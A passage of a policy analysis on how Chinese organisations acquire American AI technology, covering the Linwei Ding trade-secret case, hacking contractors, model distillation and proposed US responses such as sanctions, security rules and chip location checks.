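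Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute requires only that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). His ruling is clearer than the Ninth Circuit's commentary, but as a trial judge's decision it doesn't bind other courts.

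Chhabria let the charges proceed mainly because of the memo, since providing services to government bodies could count as benefiting the government. He was less persuaded by the argument that Ding wanted to advance China's AI goals, finding it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing". At a hearing that April, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

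At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Prosecutors replied that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. On 29 January the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

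### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

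He reasoned that Ding could not have stolen the files for a government customer he thought of only later. The theft that prosecutors had presented to the jury took place between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese government came from September to December 2023, after he had finished copying those files.

Prosecutors had argued that Ding could have planned to work with the government as early as May 2022, but Judge Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer his intention in April from what he did months later. They also argued that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that the download was a theft.

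The acquittal was therefore partly due to how prosecutors presented the case. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences". A case based on the December download might have survived, because by then Ding had written the application and the memo.

However, the evidence of a government role was weak even for December. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, took the case as a sign that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of his intentions in *United States v. Ding tests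 the limits of economic espionage* (2026).

Prosecutors did not show that the Chinese state ordered or paid for Ding's theft, or that officials knew of it while it was happening. Ding hoped for a reward afterwards. The indictment describes his application to the talent programme but no award, and his lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, so the Chinese state may have gained nothing from him.

### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

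On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The one-day difference could affect whether Ding can stay in the country, because American immigration law treats a theft conviction much more severely if the sentence is a year or longer. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and said he might have to leave the country.

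According to Mint, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In his August ruling, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both descriptions may be fair, since Ding copied files persistently for almost a year but seems to have had only a vague plan for using them. Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

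The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It used a law on trade-secret theft that the government had first applied that February, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026). The sanctions freeze property that the companies hold under American jurisdiction and prohibit nearly all transactions with them, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

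The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. The indictment alleges that on about 20 November 2023 Ding signed an agreement to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment. The indictment and MiraclePlus's denial of investing could both be accurate if the money never arrived. Google discovered Ding's earlier uploads less than six weeks after he signed, so the investors had little time to pay.

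The sanctions are not evidence of a state role. The law behind them applies to anyone who knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, whether or not a government was involved. MiraclePlus is a venture firm that the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi set up after running the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme. Ding applied to it on 30 May 2023, after the main series of uploads had ended.

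Many articles from early 2026 still describe Ding as a convicted spy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that he had stolen AI technology "on behalf of the Chinese government", and an FBI official used almost the same words in the Justice Department's announcement. Both statements went beyond the verdict, which the judge later overturned. The jury had found that Ding intended or knew that the government would benefit, not that he acted on its behalf.

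### State-owned companies in court

Prosecutors have also struggled to prove economic espionage when the accused company had much closer ties to the Chinese state. In 2018 they charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker, with conspiring to steal secrets from the American memory company Micron. A judge later found it not guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*). In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against the state-owned Pangang Group and three subsidiaries, and it cannot bring the charges again (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

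Prosecutors can drop a case even if the accused did something wrong. But state ownership of a company doesn't by itself show that officials ordered a theft, because its managers can steal to meet their own targets. Prosecutors had an intelligence officer's messages in Xu's case, but no such messages in Ding's.

### Hackers for hire

Better evidence of orders and payments comes from the leaked files of i-Soon, a Shanghai security company and hacking contractor. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of its internal files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, product descriptions and employees' chats. The company's customers included police forces, branches of the MSS and the Chinese military. Two employees told journalists that i-Soon and the police were investigating the leak, which suggests that the files were genuine.

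The i-Soon files show an ordinary business with demanding customers. Its employees competed with other contractors for government work and complained about their low pay. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon hacked some targets at the government's request and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it found. The company allegedly dealt with at least 43 police and MSS bureaus and charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

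i-Soon's work therefore covered the top three rows of the table. When the company hacked a target on request, the state had ordered the intrusion and was paying for it. When it hacked first and looked for a buyer later, the state rewarded the intrusion afterwards, and i-Soon bore the loss if nobody wanted the data. A government that buys this way can get the results of many thefts while ordering only some of them.

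American officials describe similar arrangements elsewhere. In March 2025 the United States sanctioned the data broker Zhou Shuai and his Shanghai company, accusing him of selling data from sensitive American networks. In the months before that, starting in December 2024, the Treasury Department had sanctioned three other Chinese technology companies and Zhou's associate Yin Kecheng over hacking. The State Department said Zhou and Yin had also earned large sums as hackers for hire for Chinese companies, according to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025). If a contractor works for both the government and private companies, identifying the hacker isn't enough to identify the customer. Investigators would also need a contract, a payment or a record of where the data went.

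The i-Soon leak makes it more plausible that someone could steal model weights or training know-how without a direct order and then find a buyer in the Chinese government. The files don't show anyone stealing frontier AI, however. The targets that journalists identified were mainly foreign governments, telecommunications companies and critics of the Chinese government.

### How much "awareness" shows

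The American agencies claim much less about distillation. They wrote in their September advisory that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would put distillation in the fourth row of the table only if officials also could have stopped it and chose not to.

Some Chinese officials very likely knew about the distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a public institution, published a paper in 2024 about training a Qwen model on OpenAI's answers. Since February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused specific Chinese companies of distillation. Officials could have learned of it from these sources without any secret contact with the companies.

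There is also fairly good evidence that Beijing tolerates the distillation of American models. Chinese authorities have told AI companies when they may buy American chips and have ordered state bodies not to install a foreign AI agent, so they could probably discourage large companies from distilling Claude. But in September the commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique. The ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models.

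Most unauthorised distillation is a breach of a private contract, so tolerating it is less serious than tolerating burglary. Governments don't normally stop their own companies from breaking a foreign company's terms of use. To support Mahmood's claim of a coordinated campaign, the agencies would have to show state involvement beyond tolerance, such as an official who assigned American models to different companies or a government grant that paid for the accounts.

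The Chinese state isn't more involved in the more serious offences. It openly pays for experts through talent programmes, and those hires are usually legal. Chip smuggling is a crime under American law, but Beijing has discouraged even some lawful imports of the same chips. The unproven allegation that a former Megaspeed executive had contact with the MSS concerns information about Nvidia's chief executive, not an order to smuggle chips.

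### The National Intelligence Law

American critics often argue that the difference between the Chinese state and Chinese companies doesn't matter, because the companies have to obey the state. They usually cite the 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Another article lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help.

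Senator Rick Scott's office argues in a letter about Chinese companies on American stock exchanges that "no company is truly private" in China. On this view, the Ministry of State Security can request anything that DeepSeek or Alibaba obtains, and the company can neither refuse nor tell anyone.

Others read the statute more narrowly. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that it doesn't authorise the government to make companies put back doors in their equipment. They relied partly on the words "in accordance with the law" and on a separate article that requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that foreigners read too much into Article 7. But he thinks the exact wording matters little in practice, because Chinese authorities have many other ways to pressure a company.

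Daum and the American critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would expect a Chinese company to find it very hard to refuse the MSS. A narrow reading of the statute does little to protect a company that can't safely go to court to enforce it, and repealing Article 7 would not make Alibaba independent of the government.

Either way, the law establishes only what the government can demand. It gives American companies a reason to worry about what happens to their secrets after a Chinese company gets them. But it doesn't show that the MSS told the company to get them, and it can't be used to place the Ding case or the distillation campaigns on the scale.

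### Whether incentives are enough

Despite the lack of orders, those who blame Beijing have a serious argument that government incentives can encourage theft. National plans announce which technologies the government wants, and talent programmes and local governments then offer money to people who can supply them. If officials don't ask where an applicant's technology came from, someone who stole it can collect the same rewards as someone who developed it, with less work.

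Ding's conduct fits this account well. His investor presentation cited a 2017 State Council notice that called for high-performance computing infrastructure, and his talent application offered to supply it. He could read what the government wanted in published documents, so nobody had to tell him. The i-Soon contractors who hacked first and sold later were responding to the same kind of demand.

This explanation can fit almost any case. Investigators who find a government order can cite it as proof that the state is behind the theft, and those who find none can say that the state's incentives were enough. China's plans cover nearly every advanced industry, so an engineer who takes documents to China has probably taken something the government wants. During the China Initiative, the Justice Department made an argument that would have been hard for a defendant to disprove. According to AIP,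 the department said that scientists' failure to disclose Chinese appointments reflected a systematic Chinese government effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything.

Engineers also steal from Google without help from the Chinese government. Anthony Levandowski took files on self-driving cars before he left the company in 2016, and Uber soon bought his new start-up. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, six months more than Ding received. President Trump later pardoned him. Ding's hope of getting rich from a start-up explains his conduct as well as Chinese policy does.

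I think it's plausible that Chinese rewards increase the number of thefts from American AI companies, but the argument from incentives is weak as an explanation of why a particular person stole. Ding, for example, might have stolen even without the rewards, since he copied his first file in May 2022, more than a year before he applied for one.

American developers could test the claim about numbers by checking whether engineers who left for Chinese companies took confidential files more often than those who left for American or European ones. If the rates were similar after allowing for seniority and type of work, Chinese incentives would probably add little. The developers would need to use their own records rather than court cases, because prosecutors may look harder at people leaving for China.

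Researchers could also compare talent programmes. The incentive to steal should be strongest in programmes that ask applicants for technology without checking who owns it. If applicants to those programmes were no more likely to have taken an employer's files than applicants to programmes with strict checks, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Beijing could weaken the incentive by requiring proof of ownership and cancelling awards to people who had stolen their employers' secrets. If it refused to do so after officials knew of specific thefts, the evidence that it was rewarding theft would be much stronger.

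## Penalties, security rules or openness: what the responses can do

The United States can punish Chinese organisations that take American AI, make the technology harder to take, or try to keep the people who know how to build it. It can combine these approaches, but each affects only some kinds of acquisition, and a Chinese developer blocked from one route may switch to another.

### Penalties

When Anthropic closes a distiller's account, another often replaces it within hours. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that AI companies' own defences can't deter distillation, because a developer that copies an American model gains a lot and risks almost nothing. A government can threaten the developer's access to chips, banking and foreign customers, which matter much more to it than an account.

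On 23 April 2026 the White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. In a passage that CNAS quotes, the office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with American AI companies and to hold the distillers accountable. The office cannot impose sanctions itself, so any penalties have to come from other parts of the government.

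Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) that month. It would require the State Department to regularly assess who is distilling closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. The committee that decides on Entity Listings would have to consider each company identified, and the government could freeze the companies' American assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

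The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but the full House doesn't appear to have voted on it by early December. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. H.R. 8283 was not one of them. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), though the committee's unanimous vote suggests that the bill has support in both parties.

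BIS can put distillers on the Entity List without a new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign-policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. But a listing restricts the supply of controlled items, and CNAS points out that BIS doesn't treat a model's answers as controlled items, so an American company might still be able to lawfully answer a listed developer's prompts. Distillers also already use disguised accounts to get around American companies' own bans on Chinese customers.

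Z.AI's history gives some reason to doubt that listings deter distillation. BIS listed the company in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Twenty months later, American agencies named it as one of six companies distilling American models. But this isn't a fair test of a penalty aimed at distillation, because BIS listed Zhipu for a different reason and never offered to remove it in return for not distilling American models.

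Just Security proposes raising the pressure in stages. After listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the president would declare a national emergency and forbid American cloud companies to rent them computing power for AI training. He could also freeze the assets of individual engineers and of the businesses that sell fraudulent accounts. If the distillation continued, he would block the developers themselves from the American financial system. At each stage, the government would tell developers what they had to do to get the penalty lifted.

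The penalties need such conditions to change behaviour. Suppose distillation is worth $50 million a year to a developer and a listing would cost it $200 million a year. Stopping pays only if it makes a listing at least 25 percentage points less likely (50 ÷ 200). A developer that expects Washington to list it anyway, perhaps because it sells to the Chinese military, has no reason to stop.

Penalties could also provoke retaliation that harms the United States more than distillation does. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in July, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September it threatened "firm countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale”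 AI Distillation*. Beijing made similar threats after the sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus and after the November computing rule, but it never specified what it would do. American AI companies sell little in China, so the most serious risk, according to Just Security, is a restriction on critical minerals. China has used such restrictions before, and the United States can separate very little of the heavy rare earths it needs.

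Just Security replies that gradual steps, each tied to documented conduct, would give Beijing less reason to escalate. That depends on good documentation, but the September advisory included models that DeepSeek could not have distilled in the period the agencies gave. A Taiwanese article, Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), reports critics' objections that the public list under H.R. 8283 could rest on AI companies' own accusations, and that the bill's definition of distillation relies heavily on terms of use those companies can change at any time. The critics want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. They would also limit the law to systematic extraction through deliberate account fraud, which would protect ordinary researchers.

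### Whether distillation is already illegal

Lohn told the congressional commission that it is uncertain whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the Economic Espionage Act forbids distillation. If any of them already makes it a crime, prosecutors could act without H.R. 8283.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because his job entitled him to use the database, though not for that purpose. A distiller with an ordinary account is in a similar position, but a weaker one if he returns under a false name after the company has banned him. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the start-up Power Ventures had violated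 the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. According to Just Security, this law may fit distillation better than trade-secret law because of the fraudulent accounts. According to CNAS, the false credentials may also amount to wire fraud.

Copyright is a weaker basis. American copyright protects human authorship, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself probably has no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in their answers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer could argue that its account checks are such a lock. But the distiller never gets a copy of the model's code or weights, so it is unclear which protected work the distiller has accessed. American developers also have a reason to limit their copyright claims, because a broad ruling against training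 on other people's text would help the authors who are suing them.

A company can't easily claim under trade-secret law that an answer is secret from the customer who bought it, but a large enough collection of answers may be different. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a civil case, defendants had used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. Anthropic could argue that 16 million answers likewise reveal something that no single answer does. The distiller would reply that federal trade-secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. Economic espionage would be harder to prove because of its foreign-government requirement.

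Even if the courts settled these questions, they could seldom try anyone who stayed in China. Businesses that resell access are sometimes easier to reach. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Sanctions under H.R. 8283 would avoid the problem because the government can impose them without proving a crime.

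### Security rules

Security measures protect against any thief, so a company doesn't have to find out who is attacking it or whether Beijing is responsible. This matters for model weights because investigators may never discover who stole a file. Security measures also don't require a confrontation with China. Both are good reasons to prefer them to penalties as a way of protecting weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or removing unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one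 only if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service could therefore copy a model without triggering a report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has broadly similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reports.

Lohn calls the security duties in both laws generic and wants a more specific federal standard, which could apply only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold because they can afford the work. If Congress won't pass one, he suggests that CISA might be able to order AI companies to take particular measures, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways, or at least to report breaches. After layoffs, CISA would need more staff to enforce such an order. Some members of Congress are working on a November draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for safeguards on powerful models and generally leave states free to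 enforce stricter rules, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Lohn also argues that before Congress helps AI developers with electricity, water, finance and building permits, as they are asking it to, it should demand assurances that they can protect what they build, so that China doesn't get the benefit. This condition could be easier to enforce than a fine, because a company that wants a permit has a reason to prove that it is secure before construction starts.

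Developers object mainly to the delay. Suppose strict isolation and searches slow a company's research by 10 percent, or about 1.2 months a year. If there is a 20 percent chance each year of a theft that wipes out a seven-month lead over China, the expected loss is 1.4 months a year (0.2 × 7). On these invented numbers, the protection is barely worthwhile for the country and probably not for the company, which bears only part of the harm from a theft. That is a strong argument for a federal rule, since it would slow all the leading developers together.

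### Sharing information

Security rules for weights don't stop distillation, because a distiller uses the model as a customer does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about such customers in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But a distiller can split its prompts among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, so that no company sees enough to become suspicious. Amazon also promises customers that it won't show their prompts to the model's developer.

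CNAS proposes that companies exchange "hashes" of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical prompts produce identical codes, so two companies can find out that they received the same prompt without showing each other its text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the text changes, and distillers vary their prompts, so companies would need a type that gives similar codes to similar texts.

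The companies also worry that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may exchange account indicators, network addresses and hashed prompts, much as the agencies did in 2014 for information about cyber attacks. It also wants the National Security Agency to tell companies who is behind particular accounts, which they often can't discover themselves.

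Smaller developers would need published advice. A bill introduced in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards. Distillers could also read published advice on detection, so the most useful details would have to stay private.

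### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor where they are held. One method uses the time a chip takes to reply to a server to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

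A smuggler who extracted the key could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Lohn accepts that location checks have drawbacks but thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some burden on their makers. He also wants more money for BIS so that it can investigate when chips disappear.

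### Openness

An experienced researcher who stays in California can keep improving American models, and a Chinese competitor can't get his tacit knowledge by stealing a file. Lohn therefore recommends visas that attract and keep foreign experts, places for foreign students, and a climate in which they feel welcome. Unlike penalties and security rules, these measures would give American developers more researchers as well as denying them to Chinese competitors. Visas alone may not be enough, because a researcher who expects unfair suspicion, as critics say many did during the China Initiative, may leave even if he has the right to stay.

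The objection is that admitting more foreign researchers also means admitting more possible thieves. A policy of retaining foreign graduates would have kept Linwei Ding, for example. Chinese intelligence can also pressure researchers whose parents live in China.

Excluding such people would keep out many innocent researchers for each thief it stopped. Suppose that 2 out of 1,000 foreign researchers would steal secrets, and that a background check catches half of the thieves but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The check would flag one thief and about 50 innocent people, and miss the other thief. A company can reduce the danger and lose fewer innocent researchers by controlling what each employee can copy, which would also stop an American such as Anthony Levandowski. These controls can't stop a researcher from remembering a method, however, so a company may still want closer checks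 on the few people who know its most valuable secrets.

Security and openness can also conflict. For example, the June 2026 order barred foreigners from Anthropic's top models, and foreign researchers who can't use the models they are supposed to improve have good reason to look for other jobs.

### Where acquisition may move

The table shows what each measure can reduce, what it leaves open, and how acquirers might respond.

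| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves open | Where acquisition may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and Entity Listings for distillation | Distillation by companies that need American chips, banks or customers | Theft by intelligence services; knowledge that recruits bring | New subsidiaries; open-weight models as teachers |
| Stronger protection of weights and secrets | Theft by hackers and insiders | Distillation; what researchers remember | Distillation and recruitment |
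| Information sharing between companies | Distillation through many disguised accounts | Models that people can download | Smaller providers and open-weight models |
| Chip location checks | Smuggling | Rented computing power | Foreign data centres and Chinese chips |
| Licences for remote access | Large rentals abroad | Rentals below the threshold | Smuggling |
| Visas and a welcoming climate | Researchers leaving for China | Every other channel, including theft by insiders | Remote or part-time work for Chinese organisations |

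The largest shifts are likely to be between chips and distillation. FDD Action describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls, and tighter chip controls make distillation more attractive. If American companies made distillation harder, Chinese developers would need more chips to produce the same training data themselves, and smugglers could charge more for them. Washington would have to tighten both sets of controls together, because developers could otherwise offset much of the effect of one by relying more on the other method.

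### Judging the results

The number of companies listed or accounts closed doesn't show how much acquisition these measures prevent. For distillation, American developers could run the same detection software over old and new records, so that a better detector doesn't look like an increase in distillation. They could then compare listed and unlisted Chinese companies. If detected exchanges fell by 60 percent among listed companies and by 10 percent among the others, the listings probably had a large effect, unless the listed companies had become better at hiding. The price of resold Claude access would help to check this, since a sharp rise would suggest fraudulent accounts had become harder to obtain.

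To test how well model weights are protected, companies could hire outside experts to try to steal a worthless file of the same size and give the government the results. For chips, BIS could publish the share that pass location checks. The gap between server prices in Shenzhen and Singapore would also help show whether enforcement is working, because successful enforcement raises mainly the Chinese price, while a worldwide shortage raises both. Judging visa policy would require both the share of foreign AI graduates still working in the United States after five years and the number of thefts per thousand employees. If the share of graduates staying rose and the theft rate didn't, the objection about insiders would be much weaker.

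A measure can improve the figures for the kind of acquisition it targets without reducing acquisition overall. Suppose detected distillation halves after a round of sanctions, but over the following year the price gap for servers widens and investigators find more smuggled chips. Higher prices alone could mean that enforcement had cut supply, but higher prices and larger quantities together suggest that demand has grown. In that case, smuggling would have replaced some of the distillation.
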